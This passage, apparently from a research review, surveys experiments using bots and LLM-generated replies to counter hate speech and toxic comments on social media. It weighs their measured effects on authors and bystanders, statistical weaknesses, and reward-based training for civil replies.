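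Automatic posting doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, had software detect insults on Reddit and reply with one of 35 messages that the researchers had written. In this randomised trial, messages expressing appreciation reduced the rate of further insults most, and some other strategies did not work. The insults were addressed to other users and were not necessarily hate speech. Users may well have taken the bots for people, because the accounts had a history of ordinary comments that the researchers wrote by hand.

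It is harder to explain why empathy increased deletion in the two earlier experiments but seemed to reduce it in 2024, even when the message was fixed. Bär and colleagues point out that Twitter has reportedly become more hostile, and the timing fits, since both earlier experiments ended before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. But the messages had changed too. Hangartner and colleagues' example is a single sentence that names the targeted group. Bär and colleagues based their fixed messages on that study, but their empathy messages are around 40 words long, name no group and recommend kindness in general.

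The study could also have missed a drop in overall activity like the one Hangartner and colleagues saw, because they collected at most 100 posts per user from the two weeks after the reply. A prolific user who went from 400 posts to 200 would still contribute 100. Two weeks is also half as long as the earlier teams waited. Each user got only one reply, so the results don't show whether several replies would have a larger effect or just cause more irritation.

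### Bystanders and the people under attack

Bär and colleagues measured only what the authors of the posts did, which leaves out the bystanders whom many replies are meant to reach.

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) reports the first live test of generated replies, which looked at how bystanders reacted. For nearly four weeks in August and September 2023, an account that disclosed it was a bot answered hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees on Polish Twitter. GPT-4 wrote the replies from a prompt with summaries of relevant articles and two example exchanges, so this was few-shot generation with retrieval.

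Podolak and colleagues reviewed 1,282 replies before posting and rejected 406. They rejected 238 because the tweet turned out not to be hateful, and the other 168 for reasons such as being off-topic, very poor or partly made up. Even though the model had sources, they rejected about 16% of its replies to tweets that did need an answer.

The team compared 753 tweets that got a reply with 729 that did not, using the number of new likes per new view:

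$$E = \frac{\Delta\,\text{likes}}{\Delta\,\text{views}}$$

Tweets that started a thread and gained at least 10 views got about 35 likes per 1,000 views without a reply and 27 with one, a fall of 23%. Among those that gained at least 100 views, the fall was 8% and not significant. The rate of likes did not fall significantly for tweets that were themselves replies, and in one of those comparisons it rose.

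The 23% decrease is less certain than its p-value of 0.027 suggests. That value seems to come from a test that checks only for a decrease, and a test for change in either direction would give about 0.054. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Reviewers removed tweets from the reply group when GPT-4 had written a bad answer, but they couldn't filter the control group this way because its tweets had no answers. If GPT-4 answered certain kinds of hate especially badly, the reply group ended up with fewer of those tweets.

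The bot also increased discussion. Thread-starting tweets with at least 10 new views drew 8.1 replies per 1,000 views when the bot had answered and 3.2 when it hadn't, not counting the bot's own. Podolak and colleagues didn't sort these replies by content, so the replies could be support for refugees, further abuse or both. The researchers suspect that many came from the tweet's author or from people already following the discussion. Bot replies that linked to a source drew still more responses but had no visible effect on likes.

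Gennaro and colleagues' human-written messages had a larger effect on likes. Tweets answered with a perspective message got less than half as many likes as tweets with no reply (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but the extra deletions would account for only about 4% of the total unless users mostly deleted their popular tweets. Onlookers seem to have held back from liking these tweets, perhaps because they saw from the reply that others disapproved.

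Researchers have tested newer models' replies on bystanders only in a simulation. For *Echoes of Norms*, Wang and colleagues built a mock version of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The participants were 52 young adults who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. They saw hateful posts followed by replies from a clearly labelled bot. GPT-5 wrote the replies from a few-shot prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the replies 3.33 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons, and many found the replies shallow or formulaic.

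Replies that used facts and logic scored higher than those that denounced the author or expressed solidarity. This preference for reason was clearer than in the Twitter responses in Alyahya and Aldayel's study. Several participants found solidarity from a bot hollow, and one of them said of such a reply that "it's just typing words".

On average, the replies made participants only slightly more willing to join in, and the interviews suggest that this was because people reacted in different ways. A good reply gave some people ideas for their own, but others felt that the bot had already done the job, so a like was enough. A bad reply discouraged some participants and made others want to write a better one. If the same happened on a real platform, automated replies could replace some of the human ones, which people under attack might value most. Those people were not asked in any of these experiments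 how the replies affected them.

Evidence from ordinary users suggests that a reply may not need to be very sophisticated. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. It found that the least hate followed replies that simply stated an opinion without insults, even when they contained no facts. Sarcasm could also help, especially where organised extremist groups were active. The study matched similar cases to make the comparison fairer, but it did not assign replies at random, so people may have stated plain opinions mainly in discussions that were already calmer.

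### Why success in conversation may not carry over

Chat models have done much better in experiments where people agree to a conversation. The debunking dialogues that Rabb and colleagues tested weakened belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, and other teams have used short chats to shift attitudes to policies and preferences between political candidates. An unrequested reply on social media differs from these in several ways:

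- **Length:** Bär and colleagues' model had 30 to 40 words. In a dialogue, it can ask for someone's reasons and answer them in turn.
- **Willingness:** Most persuasion experiments use paid volunteers, while the author of a hateful post may see the reply as an attack.
- **Audience:** In private, someone can concede a point at little cost. Doing so below a public post means backing down in front of followers.
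- **Outcome:** Most persuasion experiments ask people what they believe. The field experiments track what they post, which also depends on habit, mood and what other people are saying.

For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with moderators on seven Reddit forums to run an experiment. They invited people whose comments had been removed as toxic to chat privately with a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT models. About 12% responded. The experiment ran in two waves between August 2023 and April 2024 and had 893 participants, including a control group who agreed to take part but did not chat with a bot. The bots used different approaches, including telling stories, appealing to the forum's norms and encouraging self-reflection.

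In a sample of 150 conversations, 21% of participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent, and some expressed remorse. The same share showed some hostility. With the best approaches, reflection reached 38% and hostility fell to 11%. Yet over the following month, none of the approaches significantly reduced toxic behaviour compared with the control group.

Even with privacy, consent and a longer exchange, the bots did not measurably change what people posted. This makes it less likely that public embarrassment alone explains the results on Twitter. One possible reason, according to Foote and colleagues, is that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a positive conversation. The bots may have had positive conversations mainly with people who were unlikely to be toxic again anyway.

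The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Its 893 participants, if divided evenly, would make about 150 per group, which is few for behaviour that varies so much between people and that many users show only occasionally. Their comments were toxic but not necessarily hateful, and the models were from 2023 and early 2024. A stronger model might do better, but it would have to change users' habits as well as persuade them.

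### Predicting how the author will react

Some researchers have tried to make the model account for how the hateful comment's author is likely to react. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and safety methods, describes 2024 work by Hong and colleagues, who used instructions and reinforcement learning to steer counter-speech towards civil conversation.

In outline, this kind of training works like reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the reward $r(x, y)$ is a classifier's prediction of how civil the conversation will be after reply $y$ to hateful post $x$. Training adjusts the model $\pi$ to raise the average reward:

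$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

If the classifier gives one reply a 0.8 probability of a civil outcome and another 0.3, the model becomes more likely to write replies like the first. No hateful user reacts to the replies during training, so the classifier's accuracy limits how well the method can work.

A classifier trained on past conversations can easily learn correlations that don't reflect the effect of a reply. For example, if people mostly write gentle replies to mild posts, whose writers would have stayed civil anyway, the classifier will associate gentleness with civility, and a reply model trained with it will learn to be gentle with everybody. The model that Song and colleagues trained for civil conversation behaved much like this. Its replies were the most polite and the least specific in their comparison.

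*Echoes of Discord* tries to predict, from real Reddit conversations, whether someone whose hate speech is challenged will return to the conversation and, if so, whether the new post will be hateful. In the paper's opening example, a user attacks someone, another answers with a line beginning "It doesn't help to...", and the first user returns angrier. A reliable forecast could help a charity worker discard a draft likely to provoke more abuse.

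The forecast would still not explain the most common reaction, which is not to reply. In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, 1,470 users got a message and sent 418 replies in total, so at least 1,052 never responded. Fewer than one in ten users deleted the tweet. Silence avoids further hate in that thread, but it usually doesn't mean that the user has reconsidered, and a model rewarded for producing silence might learn only how to end a conversation.
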